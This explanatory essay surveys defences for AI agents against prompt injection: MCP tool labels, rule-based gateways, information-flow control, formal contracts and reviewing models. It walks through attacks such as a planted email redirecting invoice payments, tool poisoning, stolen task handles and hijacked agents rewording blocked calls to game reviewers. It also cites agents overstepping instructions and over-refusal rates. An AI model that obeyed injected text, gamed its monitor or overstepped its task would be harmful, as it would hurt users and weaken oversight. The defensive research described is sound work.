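Other researchers want the protocol to keep agents from doing the wrong thing because they misread a request. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layer in which two agents first agree on a schema, a formal list of the concepts and details that a task involves. Software then compares each request with the schema. If a user wants a flight to New York, for example, the software would detect that the city has several airports and ask which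 one, so the booking agent wouldn't have to guess.

Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, tested the idea on ambiguous general-knowledge questions and on flight bookings with a missing detail. With Claude Sonnet, accuracy on the questions rose from 35% when the model had to guess to 52% with the new layer, and accuracy on the bookings rose from 0% to 72%. Allowing the model to ask for clarification without the layer gave 44% and 67%, so most of the improvement on bookings came from asking at all. Removing the schema's list of possible meanings lowered accuracy on a sample of the questions from 51% to 35% but left accuracy on the bookings at 72%. A simulated user always answered the model's clarifying questions correctly, which probably inflates the results of any method that asks them.

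They deliberately left security out of scope, and the method would not help with the stolen payment. The thief's account number is clear, so the software would have nothing to clarify. A schema could define a valid payment as one to the account on file, but a program would still have to look up that account and compare the numbers.

### Hints and contracts

The maintainers of MCP have argued about a smaller version of this question since they added tool annotations in March 2025. A server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside systems. Any label the server omits defaults to the riskier value. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a label that it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore every label from an untrusted server. They settled on calling the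 labels hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

The Model Context Protocol's March 2026 post on annotations applies the same reasoning to the five proposals for new labels. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. A hint only informs a decision, so proposing a label that is useful only if true amounts to asking for a contract, which enforces the decision. According to the post, contracts belong in authorisation, in the transport that carries messages, or in the runtime where the tool executes. The objection is therefore to guarantees that rest on a server's description of itself, not to compulsory rules in general, since MCP's specification already covers authorisation and transport.

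That objection is strong when the server is malicious, but weaker when an honest server delivers hostile content. In the invoice example, the mail server's operator has no reason to mislead anyone, so the client could rely on the server's label for the supplier's email. The same post describes a defence of this kind in which the host would tighten its rules once untrusted content had entered the session. The client would still need to know which servers' labels to trust, and a certificate could help by establishing who runs each server. At present, most clients trust a server simply because the user installed it.

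Many servers omit the existing labels, and no client displays them when it asks for approval. Developers of autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, while large organisations want more labels than MCP offers. Supporters of compulsory rules can cite this uneven use as a result of making a safeguard optional. Requiring the labels would fix the omissions, but it wouldn't make the labels accurate.

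A tool's label is also fixed in advance, but the risk depends partly on what the tool returns. A search of the owner's mailbox might return a colleague's note or a stranger's invoice. An interest group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is considering whether to label individual responses as well as tools. None of the five proposals appears in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists what the July revision changed.

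### What the July 2026 revision changed

Maloyan and Namiot wanted MCP to tag sampling requests with their origin. The maintainers instead deprecated sampling, so it will still work for at least twelve months, but new products shouldn't adopt it. Van Gent (2026) gives mainly practical reasons in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*. Few clients supported the feature, and implementing it correctly required human approval, a way to choose models and extra security work. Van Gent also lists reduced exposure to prompt injection and data theft as a benefit.

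Sampling hasn't disappeared entirely. According to the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Python kit, the standalone request is gone, but a server that needs more input to finish a call can include the same content in its reply. The revision also requires servers to make such requests only while handling a request from the client, which earlier versions merely recommended. A malicious server can no longer prompt a user on its own initiative, but it can still do so when the agent calls one of its tools.

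The revision contains no capability certificates, no signatures on individual messages and no rule on consent for data passing between servers. It does tighten authorisation. For example, a client can no longer reuse credentials from one login service with another. This makes access harder to steal but does not affect whether an agent uses its access well.

The new headers come closer to supporting a check on actions. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of limiting each customer to ten database queries a minute. Many teams had never written such a limit because enforcing it meant parsing every message. The standard also requires servers to reject any request whose headers and body don't match, so a caller can't show the gateway one tool name and the server another.

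This protection has a gap during the transition, because the requirement to compare headers with the body applies only to the new version. A client using an older version can send unchecked headers. Körbächer advises operators to reject such requests or inspect their full contents. He also warns about a new feature that lets shared systems store a server's tool list and pass it to many clients. If an attacker tampers with a tool description in that list, every client that uses the stored copy will receive the altered description until the copy expires.

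Critics object more to what the revision removed. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri credit it with eliminating the theft of protocol sessions and unsolicited prompts from servers. But in place of a session, a server can now give the client either a handle (a string that identifies unfinished work) or an object containing the work's current state, which the client later sends back. An attacker who can guess or alter either one may be able to take over another user's task. The specification warns developers to verify these objects but doesn't prescribe a method. Backslash Security describes the result as a move from central validation in the protocol to inconsistent validation by individual developers.

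*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) points out that prompt injection makes the problem worse because a handle passes through the model's input. Suppose the payment server issues a handle for a batch of invoices that the owner has not yet approved. Text in an email could cause the assistant to reveal that handle or substitute another. An outsider who steals the handle may be able to change the batch if the server accepts the handle alone as proof, but can't use it if the server verifies that it belongs to the person making the request.

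Akamai, where Zavodchik and colleagues work, and Backslash both sell security products, so they have an interest in stressing the new duties. The old sessions never tested whether an action was appropriate, so removing them does not remove an alignment check. Körbächer sees an advantage in the change because operators can validate and audit a visible handle more easily than a session hidden in the connection. But operators have to build that validation themselves, and a careless developer may use a record's database number as its handle.

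## The case for fixed rules in middleware

Operators who have to build their own validation can put it in middleware without waiting for a new standard or for server developers to adopt one. The argument for doing so rests on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model. The model should therefore only propose actions, and ordinary code should decide which ones take effect. An attacker who hijacks the model can then request a payment, but it goes through only if the code allows it.

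Tool calls are a convenient point for this decision because, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent*, all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them. A call also has a fixed structure, so a program can test it the same way every time, however the model arrived at it.

The alternative is to write the rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow them. Microsoft tested this internally with 45 attacks and 15 legitimate requests, and reports that more than one in four attacks succeeded. The test was small, and Microsoft published it to introduce its own product, but even a much lower success rate would be too high for a tool that moves money.

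### The reference monitor

Computer security has long used this division of labour in the reference monitor, a component that sits between a program and the resources it requests, and allows or denies each request. The system must invoke the monitor for every request, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

An agent can easily break these conditions. If the invoice assistant can run commands on the owner's computer as well as call MCP tools, it may be able to reach the bank's website without passing through the gateway. If it can edit the folder that holds the gateway's rules, the gateway is no longer tamper-proof. The monitor must also be verifiable, so it cannot include a language model, because nobody can inspect billions of parameters and establish how the model will respond to every possible email.

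### A gateway with written rules

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, puts a monitor between the MCP client and its servers. A draft specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), fixes the order of the checks. When the agent requests a tool call, the gateway checks the tool against a list of banned tools and then against a list of permitted tools, if the operator has written one. If the operator has marked the tool as sensitive, the gateway requests approval through a function that the operator supplies, and refuses the call if there is no such function. It then checks whether the agent has used up its allowance of calls. The gateway logs every decision, and any component that fails must refuse the call, so that an attacker can't get a call through by crashing it.

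The gateway also scans each reply before the agent reads it. It searches for passwords and keys, personal data, URLs that could leak data, and phrases typical of injected instructions. Depending on the operator's setting, it blocks the reply, removes the suspicious text or only logs the finding. Another scanner checks tool descriptions for hidden characters and looks for tools whose names nearly match those of tools on another server. It also stores a hash of each description to detect later changes, known as rug pulls.

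These scans are deterministic, but they can still be wrong. The thief's email could be a polite notice that the supplier has changed banks, with no phrase for the scanner to match. The draft also counts email addresses as personal data and blocks flagged replies by default. Taken literally, those defaults would stop the assistant from reading almost any email, so an operator would have to loosen them. Another default is too loose. An empty list of permitted tools allows every tool, which fits poorly with the draft's principle that unknown agents start with no access.

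The gateway's list checks test the payment tool's name but not the account number. The operator's approval function receives the call's arguments, though, and the toolkit's policy engine can apply written rules to them, so a rule limiting payments to accounts in the supplier file would stop the thief. Microsoft says a typical set of rules takes less than a millisecond to evaluate. The split invoice would still pass if each half satisfied the rules, because as of April 2026 the toolkit evaluated each call separately, although Microsoft planned to add checks on sequences of calls.

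### Rules for the task at hand

A firm's standing rules have to permit every action its work requires. If an assistant sometimes emails customers, the rules must let it send email, so a hijacked assistant can use that permission to leak files even when its task is only to summarise the inbox. Progent reduces these excess permissions by giving each task its own policy.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet stated conditions. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. It then returns the reason to the agent, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content.

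An agent sometimes can't know which tools a task requires until it has started. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest to-do email says. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. A model drafts a new policy, and an SMT solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compares it with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no calls that the old one didn't. Adding the Slack tool therefore needs approval, but later restricting Slack messages to the user's own account does not. If a planted email then persuades the model to add a tool for sending mail, the solver detects that the new policy allows more than the old one, and the change needs approval.

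Progent first appeared in April 2025, and its main tests use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful as before.

These results provide little evidence about the solver. In the main tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every widening of the policy, so the approval step blocked nothing. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. The approval step could add protection with a careful user, and it need not take much time, since only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo required approval.

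Whether Progent would stop the thief depends on that first policy. The owner's request names no account numbers, so the model might allow payments to any account. The thief's account would then already be permitted, and an update restricting payments to it would take effect without approval because it narrows the policy. If the first policy allows no payments, adding one requires approval, and the owner can check the account number. A standing rule about the supplier file would be more reliable. Progent lets an organisation write such rules by hand and applies them before the task's own policy. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

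*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes the rules once at the start. A model derives them from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, and the user reviews them. The rules specify which tools and commands the agent may use, which files it may touch and which internet addresses it may contact. Calls that fit no rule go to the user, and the operator's baseline rules override the task's rules. In one example, a user wants a summary of some blog posts, and one post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside site. ClawGuard refuses the resulting command because the task doesn't require running commands and because the baseline bans access to the key. The agent then saves the summary as planned.

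ClawGuard's tests use newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On MCPTox, the tool-poisoning test described earlier, ClawGuard raised the average share of failed attacks from 62.1% to 89.5%. On a benchmark of malicious skill files, which teach agents new tasks, the share rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness. During the attack tests, however, ClawGuard refused every call it would normally have sent to the user for approval, so a user who approves some of those calls would get less protection.

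In the same tests, the five models resisted at least 92.8% of attacks from AgentDojo and two similar benchmarks without any defence, though Zhao and colleagues had rebuilt the attacks for a different agent framework. Fixed rules therefore have fewer attacks of that kind left to stop than they had with GPT-4o. They still make a large difference against tool poisoning, cutting the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 35.6% to 12.8%. The remaining attacks probably used tools and destinations that the task needed. The thief's payment is of this kind, because the task needs the payment tool and a bank account is neither a file nor an internet address.

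### Plans that an email can't rewrite

Progent and ClawGuard let the agent read the thief's email and then limit what it can do. Information-flow control also tracks which parts of a proposed action came from the email.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines this tracking with a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that plans never reads untrusted content. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. Applied to the invoices, the steps would be:

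1. A planning model reads the owner's request and writes a short program. The program reads the week's invoices, extracts each supplier's name and amount, looks up the account in the supplier file and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return data, such as a name or an amount.
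4. Each piece of data carries labels that record where it came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy written in Python checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

The planted request reaches only the second model, so it can't add a step to the program or choose another tool. It can still corrupt a value. If the program took the account number from the email, the payment tool would receive the thief's number. The label would show that the number came from the email, and a policy could block the payment.

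The policy needs careful wording. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example policy that forbids sending money if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This would stop the thief but also block payment of every genuine invoice, because those amounts arrive by email too. The firm needs a rule that requires a trusted source for the account but accepts the amount from the email. A false invoice in a real supplier's name could still trigger a payment, though the money would go to the real supplier.

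CaMeL applies its policies while the program runs, so it may catch a mistake in the plan only after most of the work is done. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses a model checker to test the plan before any tool runs. It can verify, for instance, that every path through the program looks up the account before paying. If one path doesn't, the checker returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. Because the checker treats every loop as if it could run any number of times, it can reject some safe plans.

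*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's interpreter is hard to verify. CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, and convenience features such as variables that can change type make it hard to guarantee where data flows. A language designed for security would be easier to analyse, but someone would have to build it.

### Labels that spread

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible version from Microsoft. FIDES labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it, and combines these labels by fixed rules. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

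FIDES enforces two main policies. An action with consequences may proceed only if trusted data led to it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. The first policy severely limits an ordinary agent, because once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted and the system refuses every later payment.

FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding untrusted content from the model. The model receives a placeholder, such as the name of a variable that holds an email, and can pass it to a tool without reading the contents. It can also ask a separate model with no tools to extract information from the email. If the answer can only be yes or no, such as whether the email asks for a meeting, the agent can learn it without reading any instructions planted in the email. The email can then influence the agent by at most one bit, and a policy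 may allow that risk.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025. With GPT-4o, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, no attack succeeded on either agent. The policies therefore provide the guarantee against attacks, and the hidden variables mainly help the agent finish more of its work. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

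| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary agent when both run with policies on. Averaged over the four task groups, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. A stronger model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, which handled the variables better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Other failures are deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

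The perfect security score also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real firm has no list of the attacks it will face. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so FIDES as tested offers no defence against tool poisoning. An attacker can still corrupt text without triggering a forbidden action, for example by making the second model return an empty summary.

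For the invoice assistant, FIDES would need the same exception as CaMeL, which requires a trusted source for the account but allows an untrusted one for the amount. FIDES would also close a gap in the simple rule about the supplier file. If the assistant may edit that file, it could follow the thief's email and replace the account on record, making the thief's account an approved one. Because FIDES also labels what tools write, the new entry would remain untrusted and a later payment to it would fail. A firm using only a gateway would have to forbid the assistant from editing the file.

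### What a proof can guarantee

If ordinary code makes the decision, researchers can prove things about that code that they can't prove about a model. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives such proofs for agents that look for security flaws and must attack only authorised systems.

An alignment contract is a formal list of limits on an agent. Before each action, a monitor makes five checks: the target must be within the agreed scope, the contract must allow this kind of action, no rule may forbid it, the total so far must stay within budget, and any declared disclosure must go to an approved recipient. In one example, a client allows an agent to send up to 10,000 read-only requests to its websites. If one of those sites redirects the agent to a different company's address, the monitor refuses the next request, regardless of the agent's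 reasons.

The central theorem is that, for any finite sequence of proposed actions P, Run_C(P) satisfies the contract C. Run_C(P) is the sequence that remains after the monitor for C removes the actions it refuses. The proof is by induction. Doing nothing satisfies the contract, and the monitor either refuses each further action, which changes nothing, or allows it because it has passed all five checks against the actions so far. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

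The theorem assumes nothing about the model, which may be hijacked, secretly sabotaged or only pretending to be aligned. But it assumes that the surrounding software translates each real action into the correct formal event, and that every event reaches the monitor before the action happens. Suppose a firm's software records the supplier's name and the amount of each payment but omits the account number. The thief's transfer and the genuine one would then produce the same event. The monitor would allow the thief's transfer, and the theorem would still hold because the contract has no rule about accounts.

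A contract could handle the split invoice more easily because its budgets apply to running totals. The firm could limit the total that the assistant may pay each supplier without a second signature, so splitting the invoice would no longer avoid the second signature.

David and colleagues also show the limits of their method. No program can decide for every possible tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action, so the monitor has to work while the tool runs. A monitor that can only refuse actions can't make the assistant pay the invoices on time or detect secrets hidden inside an allowed message. It also can't tell a well-meaning agent from a malicious one if both take the same actions. They write that their framework "does not solve agent alignment" and call what it does effect-constrained execution. They report no measurements of a running monitor, so their evidence is about the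 logic of the design.

### Authority that narrows with each hand-over

When the assistant passes invoices to a bookkeeping agent, a monitor that watches only the assistant no longer controls the payments. The bookkeeping agent may have wider permissions than the assistant, and an injected request could exploit them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes that an agent should never receive more authority than the agent that delegated to it.

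Under this scheme, a signed record of authority travels with the task. At each hand-over, the gateway computes the next agent's authority, which covers only the resources, actions and types of data that both its own role and the delegating agent's authority allow. The next agent inherits every ban from both. It also inherits the spending already charged to the task, so an agent can't get a fresh budget by delegating. From these rules, Muruaga proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one hand-over to the next.

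The gateway also records the kinds of action taken in a session and blocks forbidden combinations. For example, a rule can prevent an agent from reading confidential documents and sending email in the same session, which makes Willison's warning about the lethal trifecta enforceable. Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence can produce a forbidden outcome if the list of banned combinations covers every such outcome and the gateway handles requests one at a time.

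Muruaga tested the gateway separately from the model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's work after its first legitimate call. On AgentDojo, data theft succeeded in 75–100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the type of task, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries. The gateway also stopped all 544 data-theft attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, but 60.4% of that benchmark's direct attacks still succeeded because they needed only one permitted action.

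The proof holds only if the list of banned pairs is complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair, data theft on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%. The gateway also hindered legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, task completion on AgentDojo fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway denied every request for approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them. All of these benchmarks are synthetic, and Muruaga designed the tests in which the attacker knows the rules. An attacker can also split a forbidden combination across two sessions, because the gateway's memory lasts for only one.

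For the invoices, the record could cap the bookkeeping agent's weekly payments and ban it from changing supplier records, which would limit the loss but might not prevent it. To pay emailed invoices, the agent must both read outside email and send money, so the owner's declared task would have to lift any ban on that combination. The thief's transfer would then be a single permitted action with a wrong account number, which Muruaga leaves to other checks. The bookkeeping company would also have to run a gateway that enforces the owner's limits.

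### Decisions that the rules leave open

These systems still rely on fallible judgement. A model writes the policies in Progent and ClawGuard and the plan in CaMeL, while people write the standing rules and approve exceptions. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026), a position paper led by researchers at NVIDIA, accepts this limitation but argues that fixed rules are still valuable.

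Some researchers think some judgement is unavoidable because plans fail. A missing software component can break a plan made in advance, and an agent fixing a program can't know at the start which files it will need. CaMeL's fixed plan suits predictable work, such as paying regular suppliers, better than open-ended work. AgentDojo results largely miss this limitation because only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy. But an agent that changes its plan in response to what it reads gives an attacker a way to influence that plan.

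Xiang and colleagues would let a model make some of these decisions while restricting what it sees and what it can decide. For example, a model could judge a proposed policy change from a structured description, without reading the email that prompted the change. They criticise an earlier version of Progent for giving raw tool results to the model that updates the policy. The current version still does this when the model drafts a change, but the solver now prevents the model from widening the policy on its own. Progent withholds the tool's result in an earlier step, when a model decides whether the policy may need an update.

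This is a reasonable answer, though Xiang and colleagues don't test how much the restrictions help. They also warn that the standard benchmarks use fixed attacks that don't adapt to the defence. A rule that blocks payments to unknown accounts will block them however cleverly the thief writes, so long as the rule is correct and every payment passes through it. But where a model drafts the rule after reading outside text, a more persuasive email could lead it to write a worse rule, so the published success rates may be too optimistic.

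People have to settle cases where the user's intention is unclear. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and neither the supplier file nor the email can show whether this one has. The middleware can hold the payment and alert the owner that the account is new, which is much easier to notice than changed digits in a routine confirmation window. The owner can then call the supplier on a number the firm already has.

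## The case for a second model that reviews each action

Holding a payment for the owner works only if the owner reads the alert, and people who get many alerts tend to stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment for the company, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people with more to lose might do better.

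Written rules reduce the number of alerts, but they test features such as a tool's name, an address or an amount, which don't establish whether an action fits the user's request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against such deletions would obstruct a user who did mean the shared branches, and a rule allowing them would permit this mistake. Supporters of a reviewing model conclude that something that understands language has to compare each action with the request before the action takes effect.

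*StepShield* (2026) gives some support for using a second model as a reviewer. In its tests on rogue agents, a model acting as judge caught 95.4% of the rogue behaviour and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the rest. A guard that matched fixed patterns caught 86% but raised false alarms on 78%. About 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the pattern guard's. The result doesn't establish that a model would outperform the policies in Progent or FIDES, though. Those policies test a call's arguments or the origin of its data, which is less crude than matching patterns.

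### What the reviewer receives

A reviewing model may receive the agent's plan or its earlier calls, along with the request and the proposed tool call. More context helps it judge the call, but that context can include text planted by an attacker, so designers have to choose what to withhold.

Google gives Chrome's User Alignment Critic only metadata. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, accepts that the critic has less context as a result, but argues that its job is also simpler because it only has to approve or reject an action. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it.

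Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with a reviewing model. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving a bad call, and removes tool results because hostile text comes in through them. If text on a web page leads the agent to try to send passwords to an outside site, the reviewer hasn't seen that text and can still reject the call.

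When Anthropic restored the removed material, the reviewer got worse at catching agents that exceed their instructions. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, the reviewer had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. But under the chosen design, if the agent names a particular job to cancel, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

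OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that judges any action that requires Codex to leave its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer typically receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts itself. It reviews MCP calls only if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval. A server might therefore avoid review by falsely labeling a destructive tool as read-only.

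Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a large model to compare the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original objective. It is part of LlamaFirewall, a set of security tools that Meta uses in production, although Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, call this component "still experimental". Each verdict includes an observation, a line of reasoning and a true-or-false conclusion about whether the agent has deviated, as shown in Meta's *alignment check scanner tutorial*. The check can reveal that an agent's goal has been hijacked before the agent makes a harmful call. But an injection that has shaped the agent's reasoning can reach the reviewing model through that reasoning.

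### Correction instead of refusal

If AlignmentCheck detects an instruction that an attacker has planted in a legitimate task, it stops the whole task, which defeats the attack but leaves the user's work undone. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning the reviewer's analysis to the agent instead, so that the agent can choose a safer call. With the paper's reviewer, TS-Guard, agents made 65% fewer harmful tool calls on average and completed about 10% more of their legitimate work under attack.

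Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, give their reviewer, Tri-Guard, a separate option for correcting the agent's plan. Before each tool call, Tri-Guard reads the request, the history, the plan and the proposed call, and returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse". "Refuse" is for tasks that were harmful from the start. "Update" adds an explanation of the problem to the agent's input. The agent then writes a new plan for Tri-Guard to check, up to a set number of attempts.

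Sun and colleagues also ran TS-Guard inside the same system, which helps separate correction from detection. The table gives averages over the four agents they tested, all with instructions planted in tool results.

| Reviewer | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 41.5% |
| TS-Guard | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| Tri-Guard | 7.8% | 72.7% |

TS-Guard stopped slightly more attacks, but agents finished only a third as many tasks with it as with Tri-Guard. The benefit varied by agent. GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of tasks with no reviewer and 72.8% with Tri-Guard, while the success rate of attacks on it fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. Correction therefore increases task completion most for agents that injections easily disrupt.

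Coding products use a simpler form of correction. When the reviewer blocks a call in Claude Code, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials it receives.

An explanation could also help a hijacked agent reword a harmful call until it passes. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the reviewer, and Codex stops after repeated denials. The system in *StepGuard* (2026) prompts the agent to reconsider but hides the reviewer's reasoning, so a hijacked agent has less information to exploit, though an honest agent also gets less help.

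### A constitution the user chooses

These reviewers mostly compare an action with the user's request and a security policy. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also applies the user's values. The user picks one or more "constitutions", or written sets of rules, such as rules for a vegan diet, Jewish dietary law or a company's code of conduct. The user also sets how strictly each one applies, on a scale from 1 to 5. A fixed set of basic ethical rules, the Universal Ethical Floor, applies to everyone.

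Before the agent acts, a component called the compliance enforcer intercepts its plan, and the Superego agent compares the plan with these rules. It can allow the plan, block it, suggest or make a change, or ask the user. For example, if a shopping agent plans to buy a snack containing nuts for a user who is allergic to them, the Superego could propose a different snack.

An MCP server supplies the chosen constitutions to applications such as Claude's desktop app or Cursor. The protocol carries their text, but the host or the Superego has to enforce them. Watson and colleagues have only outlined how to resolve conflicts between constitutions, including whose should take priority.

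They tested the fixed ethical rules on two benchmarks. On a set of HarmBench prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers, the share of harmful responses fell from 9.1% to 2.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.7% to almost zero for GPT-4o. On AgentHarm, which gives agents both harmless tasks and harmful ones such as fraud, the refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from 52.6% to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 72% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.

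The same version refused about 75% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks with Gemini and 52% with Claude, compared with 5% and 2.3% without the Superego. Watson and colleagues then revised the rules in plain language, for instance by telling the Superego to assume that users are entitled to use accounts they can access. With Claude, refusals of harmless tasks fell to 2.27%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only to 96.6%. An advantage of a written constitution is that these changes required no retraining. But they revised the rules after studying mistakes on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

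The benchmarks also didn't test the personal constitutions. In a trial with 28 of them, the agent planning a picnic used only a few and cited others that didn't exist. Both benchmarks consist of harmful user requests, so they provide little evidence about injected text. The revised Superego allowed few harmful tasks. One was to check a clinic's email for illegitimate prescription requests and confirm the paid ones. The Superego apparently missed that confirming them meant sending emails, perhaps because it lacked information about the agent's tools.

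Watson and colleagues also found that the built-in filters of the models they used could affect verdicts. When their analysis found no violation, it returned "PROCEED", but a monitor running on an OpenAI model often changed this to "PROCEED WITH CAUTION". They traced the warning to the request to inspect the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI's policy apparently treats as sensitive, rather than to the proposed action or the user's rules. An operator who switches to another company's model may therefore get different verdicts from the same constitution.

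The same model can also change its verdicts under the same rules. Watson and colleagues added a clause that told the Superego to override certain requests and have the agent write a poem about trees. The Superego complied at first, but after repeated attempts it refused until they changed the ethical rules to permit the override. They welcome this as a sign of healthy suspicion, but a firm that wants the same request to get the same answer every time, as Microsoft does, would regard it as a defect.

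### How often reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can miss a harmful action or block a harmless one, and reducing one error usually increases the other. The published error rates come from different tests, so readers can't use the table to rank the products.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck | Meta's private set of attacks | 17% | 2.5% |
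| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | as above |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | about 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
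| Codex, April 2026 | Artificial injections that run code, leak secrets or upload data | 0.7% | as above |

The AlignmentCheck rates come from *Cybersecurity for Agents*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research. It also reports that LlamaFirewall as a whole cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.7%, but that reduction includes the effect of a separate filter for incoming text. Parker gives no error rates for Chrome's critic.

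Claude Code's two-stage design shows the trade-off between missing harmful calls and blocking harmless ones. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. By itself, it missed 6.6% of 52 real harmful calls and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage reasons about the calls that the first one flagged. Adding it cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That is about nine of the 52 calls, so the true miss rate could be much higher or lower.

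In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Written rules don't have this weakness, because applying them doesn't involve inferring consent.

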